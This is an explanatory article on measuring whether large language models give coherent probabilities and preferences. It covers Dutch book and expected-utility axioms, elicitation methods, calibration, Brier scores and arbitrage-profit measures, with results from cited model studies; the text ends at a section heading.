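# Do Large Language Models Have Coherent Probabilities and Preferences, and How Can It Be Measured?

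## What does coherence require, and how can a language model be tested for it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. People increasingly ask these programs how likely an event is, or which of two options is better. Probability theory and expected utility theory give exact conditions under which a set of answers could come from one consistent believer or chooser. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out most of these conditions between the 1920s and the 1940s, with human beings in mind.

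A language model's probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Its choices are coherent if a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, could have produced all of them. Coherence depends on how several answers fit together, so a 70% forecast of rain tomorrow cannot be incoherent by itself. But if the forecaster also gives a 40% chance of a dry day, the two probabilities add up to 110%, which is a mistake whether or not it rains.

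### Probabilities and Dutch books

Three axioms define a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in roughly this form:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every claim A.
- P(A) = 1 if A is bound to be true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to light rain tomorrow and 20% to heavy rain, and counts any rainy day as one or the other. By the third axiom, the probability of rain must be 70%. Since it must either rain or stay dry, the second and third axioms leave 30% for a dry day. Heavy rain can't be more probable than rain, because every day of heavy rain is a day of rain. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, makes the same point with height: nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five. The axioms by themselves don't require any particular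 probability of rain, so a forecaster who gives 10% to rain and 90% to a dry day also satisfies them.

These axioms apply to the probabilities an agent holds at one moment. Bayesian updating adds that when the agent learns E, its new probability for a hypothesis H should equal its old conditional probability P(H | E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E).

Bets can reveal a violation. An agent who gives an event a probability of 50% should regard $0.50 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of a person who pays $0.50 for a ticket on rain and $0.60 for a ticket on no rain. The tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them pays $1, so the buyer loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee the agent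 a loss. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, an opponent could have guaranteed the agent a loss by buying the tickets from the agent instead of selling them.

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If an agent's betting prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse for finite sets of bets, showing that no guaranteed loss is possible if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they do not allow a Dutch book.

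Because the implication runs in both directions, a researcher can search for a Dutch book instead of checking the axioms case by case. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the most profitable one using only the stated probabilities and the logical relations among the events. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) builds on this feature and points out that if the search finds no Dutch book in a set of answers, no other test of those answers can show that the model is incoherent. This guarantee covers only the questions asked, so a larger set of events may still reveal incoherence.

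### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The notation A ≼ B means that an agent finds option B at least as good as option A. The agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B, when A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not. The agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. A lottery yields one of several outcomes, each with a known probability, and {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The outcomes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

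Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some quantity if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can rank every pair, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Rankings do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B for some probability p. Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in between.
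- Independence: A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}, for every C and every p above zero. Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of $2,400, common to both options, is replaced by a 66% chance of nothing. Under independence, a part common to both options should not matter, so a person who takes the safer option in one choice should also take it in the other.

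The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u fits an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A utility of 0.7 therefore means nothing until someone fixes two points on the scale. The theorem also gives no way to compare utilities between agents. If one language model assigns an outcome a utility of 5 and another assigns it 3, this does not show that the first values the outcome more.

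For example, suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to a mug. We set u(mug) = 0 and u(car) = 1, then vary the odds in a lottery between the car and the mug until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the bicycle. If this happens at a 70% chance of the car, then u(bicycle) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That single number also determines how the agent must value other gambles. An even gamble between the bicycle and the mug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the agent must be indifferent between it and a 35% chance of the car. The axioms give the same result without using utilities. Independence lets the agent swap the bicycle for the 70% lottery it equals, and half of a 70% chance is a 35% chance. If the agent instead reports indifference at 50%, no utility function can fit both of its answers. If the utility scale ran from 1 to 5, the bicycle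 would score 3.8 and the gamble 2.4, but the prediction would still be 35%.

For preferences, the counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together leave it with less than it had at the start. Suppose A ≼ B and B ≼ C, but C ≺ A, which violates transitivity. An agent that owns A will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then give up C plus a small payment to get A back. The agent owns A again but has lost the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

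Completeness and transitivity alone yield much less than the full theorem. For a finite set of options, they guarantee an ordinal utility function, which records the order of the options but not the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why such numbers cannot rank gambles. A 50–50 gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it ranks above a 50–50 gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes, but the second gamble then averages 5 and ranks higher.

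Researchers who study language models do not all use "coherent" in the same sense. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of preferences coherent when it is complete and transitive, and treats agreement with expected utility as a separate property. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests for all four axioms. It describes a coherent preference as a stable ordering that does not change with the framing of the question or the method of asking, so a model could meet the first paper's standard and fail this one.

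Continuity and completeness are also hard to test in practice. Continuity asserts only that some probability p exists, and as Andrews notes, conditions of this kind have no content for a finite set of options. Experiments can instead test a related question, whether a model's switching point between a lottery and a sure outcome is sensible. Completeness holds trivially if preference means only what an agent chooses when it has to choose. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" will always produce a choice, whether or not the model has made anything like a judgement.

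### Getting an answer out of a model

The axioms apply to probabilities and preferences, but a language model produces text, so testing it requires a procedure that turns the text into a probability or a choice. This procedure, called elicitation, covers the wording of the prompt, the format of the answer, the number of samples and the way they are combined. The options for elicitation depend on how a model generates text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

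A researcher with access to token probabilities can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". Numerical answers take more work because a model may write "23" as two tokens, "2" and then "3". For models that do this, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second given the first. For the answer "2", it counts only the probability that the model writes "2" and then stops, which excludes answers such as "20". The interfaces used in the study returned only the five most probable tokens at each position. Analyses that needed the whole distribution left out cases where valid answers made up less than 90% of the visible probability. Some companies' interfaces reveal no token probabilities.

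Repeated sampling needs no such access. Researchers ask the same question many times in fresh sessions and count the answers. The count depends heavily on the software's settings. In a worked example from *Heads or Tails* (2025), a model's token probabilities lean only slightly towards "heads", but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, yields "heads" on every toss. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities does not guarantee a faithful count either. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model was good at judging which bias a set of coin flips had come from but bad at generating flips with a given bias.

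Most work on forecasting asks the model to state a probability. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, a 2025 study of how models judge conditional statements, notes that this method works on any model, allows reasoning before the answer, and lets the model treat a claim as a whole instead of token by token. But the number comes without any breakdown and can vary from one sample to the next. A stated probability also doesn't have to match any belief inside the model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) say they measure the coherence of the model's responses, which may or may not reflect what it "truly" believes.

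Researchers usually test preferences with a forced choice, a prompt that offers two options and accepts only one of them as the answer. Mazeika and colleagues put each pair to a model twenty times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each option. Swapping the order keeps a bias towards the first option from looking like a preference for one of the two. But a model that always picks the first option then scores ten to ten, which looks the same as perfect indifference.

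These methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things. The token probability of "yes" is the probability that the model will write "yes", which can differ from the probability that the answer is yes. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% probability and must say in one word whether it will rain. The sensible reply is "yes" every time, so its token probability for "yes" may be close to 1 and repeated sampling may give "yes" in every session, while its stated probability may still be 70%. A mismatch between methods therefore does not by itself violate the axioms, though a researcher who mixes numbers from several methods can easily mistake it for incoherence.

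Methods that aim at the same target can still disagree considerably. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five small open models had given to factual questions and changed only the text before each answer. The models gave the tokens of their own answers an average score of 0.149 after the bare question, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change also changed whether token probabilities or stated probabilities were better calibrated, that is, closer to the observed frequency of correct answers. The shift in scores also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

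The probabilities that models state also depend on the answer format, and not only in small models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared asking for one probability with asking for five candidate probabilities and a weight for each, which he then averaged. In all 15 configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the five-candidate format reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also changed how far the probabilities moved after new information, from 13.7 points less in one configuration to half a point more in another.

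Tak and colleagues found that models complied with the four axioms more often in reasoning mode, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But writing first can also make a measurement less accurate. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) asked models whether particular shoppers would respond to offers such as coupons. They read the probability of "yes" either immediately or after the model had written a few sentences of reasoning. The immediate reading ranked the shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to evidence that the written sentences leave out or distort, which is then lost to the final answer. Most of the models had been specially trained on customer data, and the largest gaps appeared among those models.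 For GPT-5.5, a general model whose interface hides token probabilities, the researchers instead compared a number the model wrote before its reasoning with one it wrote after, and the gap was only 1.4 points.

### Which agent is under test

The axioms of coherence apply to the attitudes of a single agent. If one person gives rain a 70% chance and another gives it 40%, they disagree, but this doesn't make either of them incoherent. A test of coherence therefore has to assume that all the answers in a batch come from the same agent. That assumption is easy to make for a human subject but harder for a language model, because one set of trained parameters produces the answers in many separate sessions, normally with no memory of the others and often under instructions that assign the model a character or a job.

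Some researchers hold that the instructions determine what role a model plays. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes two versions of this idea. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to imitate the various agents who wrote their training text, so that a prompt in effect selects one of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation is best understood as playing a role that the prompt specifies. On either view, the preferences belong to the role and can differ from one role to another.

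Experiments partly support this. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured the utilities of one model under several personas. An evil persona tended to rank low what the model's ordinary Assistant persona ranked high, and vice versa. Pooling the two personas' choices would therefore produce many contradictions, even if each persona were perfectly consistent. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. The experimenters could change which name the models favoured with a line such as "You are ChatGPT".

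Andrews concludes from this that a researcher should fix one role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and test for coherence within that role, since it is unclear why separate roles should agree. This removes one source of spurious incoherence, but it doesn't settle whether separate sessions under the same role count as one agent.

Andrews and Sarkar treat separate sessions as one agent. They gave every session the same forecaster's instruction and asked about only one of 14 events for a stock's next-day return, because real users also ask their questions in sessions that share nothing. The answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were incoherent. Chance variation explains little of this, since 95% of the answers were identical across five repetitions. When the same model received all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Someone who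 defines the agent as whatever writes a single reply would therefore call the model very nearly coherent on these questions. That result doesn't help users who rely on its answers one at a time, so for them the collection of sessions is the right thing to test.

Different models can express different preferences even when given the same role. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a traveller's age, education and departure airport and asked for a probability for each of 300 possible destinations. Each model's five most likely destinations stabilized quickly over repeated requests. Llama models of different sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, differed by 0.36 to 0.50 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions, while changes to the prompt moved a model's answers by only 0.13 to 0.33. A finding about one model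 is therefore weak evidence about larger or smaller models in the same family.

A model may not act as one fixed agent even within a single conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's responses to the same question before and after a long task such as reading or discussion. It records the model's choice between two opposed statements, its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and its behaviour. A change can be coherent, since Bayesian updating requires the probability to move if the intervening text contained evidence on the question. If the text contained no such evidence, the model has given two probabilities for one event on the same information, and no single distribution contains both.

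## How does coherence differ from calibration and accuracy?

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of a dry day is coherent whether or not it rains, because these probabilities add up to 100%. Calibration and accuracy depend on the actual weather. A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. They are accurate if their probabilities are close to what happened on each day.

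Suppose a forecaster gives separate probabilities for rain and for a dry day, over ten days on which it rains five times:

| Days | Stated chance of rain | Stated chance of a dry day | Total | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 80% | 130% | 1 | 4 |
| 6–10 | 50% | 20% | 70% | 4 | 1 |

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on each of ten days, and it rains on five of them. The same forecaster gives dry weather an 80% chance on five of those days, four of which are dry, and a 20% chance on the other five, one of which is dry. Each probability matches how often the event happened, but the chances of rain and dry weather add up to 130% on some days and 70% on the others. An opponent could therefore make a Dutch book against the forecaster every day, which is a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster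 a loss. A calibration test doesn't detect this because it doesn't compare the two probabilities for the same day.

A second forecaster faces the same ten days:

| Days | Stated chance of rain | Stated chance of a dry day | Total | Rainy days | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 6–10 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 4 | 1 |

These probabilities are coherent but badly wrong. Events the forecaster put at 90% happened 20% of the time, and events it put at 10% happened 80% of the time.

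### Calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into groups of similar probability, often ten groups that each cover a tenth of the scale. In each group they compare the average stated probability, p̄, with the share of events that happened, ȳ. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts n in each group out of N in total:

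ECE = Σ (n/N) × |p̄ − ȳ|

The first forecaster above has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.70.

A forecaster can reach a low expected calibration error (ECE) without knowing much. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They also point out that calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model can be well calibrated across a whole benchmark but badly calibrated on one topic within it.

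The Brier score measures accuracy. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome rewards honest forecasts. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance. The forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. A scoring rule is proper if, like the Brier score, it gives forecasters their best expected score only when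 they report the probability they actually believe.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Miscalibration is Σ (n/N) × (p̄ − ȳ)², the squared counterpart of the ECE.
- Resolution is Σ (n/N) × (ȳ − base rate)², where the base rate is the share of all the events that happened. It is high when the forecaster's groups differ widely in how often their events happen.
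- Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate). It depends only on the questions.

A forecaster that always states the base rate has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) calculates these three terms for Claude Opus, which answered about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without searching for information. Its score was 0.012 (miscalibration) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty) = 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved this only to 0.181. The larger weakness was low resolution, since the model rarely separated the events that would happen from those that would not. The Claude models in the study, versions 4.1 to 4.6, are now several generations old.

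### Why every incoherent forecast has a better coherent rival

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its not happening. Exactly one of these claims will be true. The squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the true claim and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for the false one, so the total is 0.52 whether or not the event happens. Giving each claim 0.5 would lower the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case.

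| Forecast for the event and its negation | Total penalty if the event happens | Total penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The 0.5 forecast dominates the 0.6 forecast, meaning that it scores better whatever happens. De Finetti first studied such cases using the squared penalty. Predd and colleagues then proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent forecast, and no coherent forecast is dominated by any other forecast. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough, and that this condition cannot be weakened further.

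The proof has a simple geometric form for the squared penalty. The two probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a square. The true outcome is the corner (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it does not, and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to that corner. Coherent forecasts lie on the line between these corners, because their two probabilities add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces each squared distance by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50.

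With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the possible outcomes. The point in the solid nearest to an incoherent forecast is again closer to every corner than the forecast is. The guaranteed gain therefore grows with the distance between a forecast and the nearest coherent one. Andrews notes that a 2025 forecasting benchmark by Daniel Paleka and colleagues measures inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed gain.

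The theorem promises a better score, and the better score need not come with better calibration. The nearest coherent forecasts to those of the first weather forecaster are 35% for rain and 65% for a dry day on days 1 to 5, and the reverse on days 6 to 10. Over the 20 forecasts, the results are:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
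| First (calibrated, incoherent) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0 |
| First, made coherent | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |
| Second (coherent, miscalibrated) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Making the first forecaster coherent improves its Brier score but raises its calibration error from 0 to 0.15. The Brier score improves because resolution increases. The forecaster's probabilities for a dry day contained information that its constant 50% for rain did not, and after the correction both probabilities reflect that information.

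A coherent forecast can still be a bad one. By the theorem, each incoherent forecast has at least one better coherent rival, but many other coherent forecasts can be worse. If the event does not happen, the coherent pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a total squared error of 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6. Logic alone cannot determine which coherent forecast is best, since each of them beats any given rival in at least one outcome. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities are perfectly coherent. In their own tests of 15 models, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this is a finding about those models and does not follow from the theorem.

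### How well calibrated are models now?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. Those models had only been trained to predict text. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can worsen calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people rate highly. Nel suggests that people may rate confident answers above hedged ones.

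Later work shows that the effect depends on what the training rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several versions of one model, each trained with a different proper scoring rule as its reward. On 965 new questions, every version had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE than the starting model. The version trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier score, while a version trained on a logarithmic rule had the lowest ECE. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also warns that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

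Nel tested five models from late 2025 on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude scored better than a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

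The evidence on reasoning is weak because GPT-5.2 probably used the answer format incorrectly. The required format was "yes" or "no", followed by the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have given the probability that its chosen answer was correct, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 have the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 probabilities below 50%, which fits the intended format, so its ECE of 0.120 is the most trustworthy of the five.

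More recent models do better on forecasting when they can search for information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026 and let the models search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had an ECE of 0.110, though their Brier scores were close, at about 0.17 and 0.18. Small samples inflate ECE. If 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, while Claude's is well above the level expected by chance.

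Searching lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models that could search. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 although its Brier score improved.

Good calibration on world events does not carry over to every kind of question. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a model that estimated its own chance of solving each of 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time and far worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by always answering 10%. The estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, since a solved conjecture had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than an unsolved one, compared with 50% for guessing. Their order could therefore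 help someone decide which conjectures to try first, even though the estimates were much too high on average.

Models can also give probabilities that are systematically too low, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did when judging scientific evidence in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They too scored worse than always answering 50% would have, even though they distinguished stronger cases from weaker ones better than chance. Telling the models that half of the cases were positive helped somewhat, but training on proper scoring rules helped much more, bringing the best Brier score down to 0.177.

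### Measuring coherence and calibration together

Matta and colleagues measured both properties in Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and compared several ways of estimating its confidence. One method prompts the model for the probability that its answer is correct. Another, SliCK, takes 16 answers to the same question and uses the share that agree in meaning as the confidence.

The stated confidences were almost all close to 100%, and their root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778, compared with 0.251 for SliCK. But the stated confidences did better on one test of coherence, which used two-step questions such as asking for the mayor of the city where a certain author was born. Anyone who answers the whole question correctly must also get the second step right, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step once the first answer is known.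 SliCK's confidences broke this rule on 31% of questions, and the stated confidences broke it on 4.9%.

A single coherence check can favour a poor measure of confidence. The stated confidences passed because a model that is nearly certain of everything has little room to give the harder question a higher confidence than the easier one. They failed badly on another test, which requires the model's confidences in its different answers to one question to add up to 1. Their sum was off by 5.06 on average. SliCK passes that test automatically because its confidences are shares of a whole.

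The 31% figure relies on shares that vary by chance because each is based on only 16 samples, and how often a model repeats an answer may not equal its confidence in it. The two-step test also used different questions from the calibration test, so it does not show both properties in the same answers.

Calibration and coherence improved together in one of the paper's experiments but moved in opposite directions in another, although its abstract suggests that they are "orthogonal". Asking a small Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its violations of the multiplication rule for joint probabilities from 0.244 to 0.144. Of two larger Llama models, the version with additional training on human feedback had a slightly lower calibration error, but its violations of the same rule were 15% larger and its confidence no longer separated right answers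 from wrong ones.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) comes closer to measuring both properties in the same answers. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, only one of them correct. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, and the two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev missed this total by 0.064 on average. Qwen missed it by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the first token of its answer. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

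When exactly one of three labels is correct, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for them must average one third, which is also the fraction of labels that are correct. Jev's probabilities averaged 0.380, so they were both incoherent and miscalibrated, and the researchers could detect this without knowing any of the correct answers. A calibration test that asked Jev to choose among the three labels would have missed the bias, because Jev's probabilities always add up to 1 in that format.

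Coherence checks also catch errors that cancel out in an average. Qwen's stated probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 1.054 on average, only 0.054 above the correct total. The average absolute difference from 1 was larger, at 0.122, because some sums were too high and others too low. Only 11.9% of the sums were off by more than 0.1, but those errors tended to be large. A forecaster who gave every label one third and every negation two thirds would pass all of these checks while knowing nothing about the items, so the researchers also compared each model's most probable label with the correct one. The two labels matched on 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's first-token probabilities.

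## How incoherent are the probabilities that models state?

A single rounding error can make a set of probabilities incoherent, so nearly every language model would fail a pass-or-fail test of coherence. Comparing models requires a measure of how incoherent their probabilities are. One measure is the amount a bettor could be certain of winning if a model's probabilities were used as fair prices for bets.

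### De Finetti's theorem and arbitrage profit

The measure is based on the Dutch book theorem, which researchers usually credit to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). According to the theorem, stated probabilities are incoherent exactly when they allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Andrews and Sarkar used this theorem to test forecasts of stock returns. Each event concerns z, a stock's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible values of z into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges are the atoms, the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish, and exactly one of them will occur. Every event is a set of atoms. Four atoms form 16 sets, and the test uses the 14 that are neither impossible nor certain.

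The incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the atom belongs to the event and a 0 otherwise. The table shows three of the 14 rows, with the probabilities from a particularly incoherent set of answers that Andrews and Sarkar use as an example.

| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or above | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
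| z is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| z is between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

A bettor can buy or sell tickets on each event i at the stated probability pᵢ. A ticket pays 1 if the event happens. The stake bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys, and it is negative if the bettor sells. Arbitrage profit is the largest gain that the bettor can guarantee:

Arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

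The sum is the bettor's gain if atom j occurs. The minimum is the gain in the atom that is worst for the bettor, and the maximum is the best worst case that any set of bets can achieve. Without the limit of one unit on the total stake, the bettor could keep doubling the profit by doubling every bet. A computer can solve this as a linear program by finding the largest number t such that some set of bets gains at least t in every atom. Andrews has proposed using the result as a penalty in training.

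In the example, the first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833 instead of 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects on that range's ticket and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 in every case.

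Arbitrage profit also equals the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest difference on any single event. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes the sum correct, and no smaller adjustment would.

To prove this, suppose that some coherent forecast differs from the stated probabilities by at most d on every event. If that forecast gave the true chances, a bettor with one unit of stakes would gain at most d on average. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average gain, so the arbitrage profit is at most d. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that some set of bets reaches this limit when d is as small as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a proof along these lines and credits the result to earlier work, including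 a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger.

An arbitrage profit of 0.01 therefore means that the forecast can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most one percentage point. The profit is smaller than the error in a sum because the correction is spread over several probabilities. For example, if a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.10, the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

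The linear program is fast when there are few atoms, but the number of atoms grows quickly. Four ranges on each of four days give 256 atoms, and 20 unrelated yes-or-no events give more than a million. Dragonevskiy notes that checking complete coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking only small groups of events is much easier but can miss incoherence. If three events exclude one another and a model gives each of them 40%, every pair is coherent, and the incoherence appears only in a bet on all three, because their probabilities total 120%.

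### Fifteen models on stock returns

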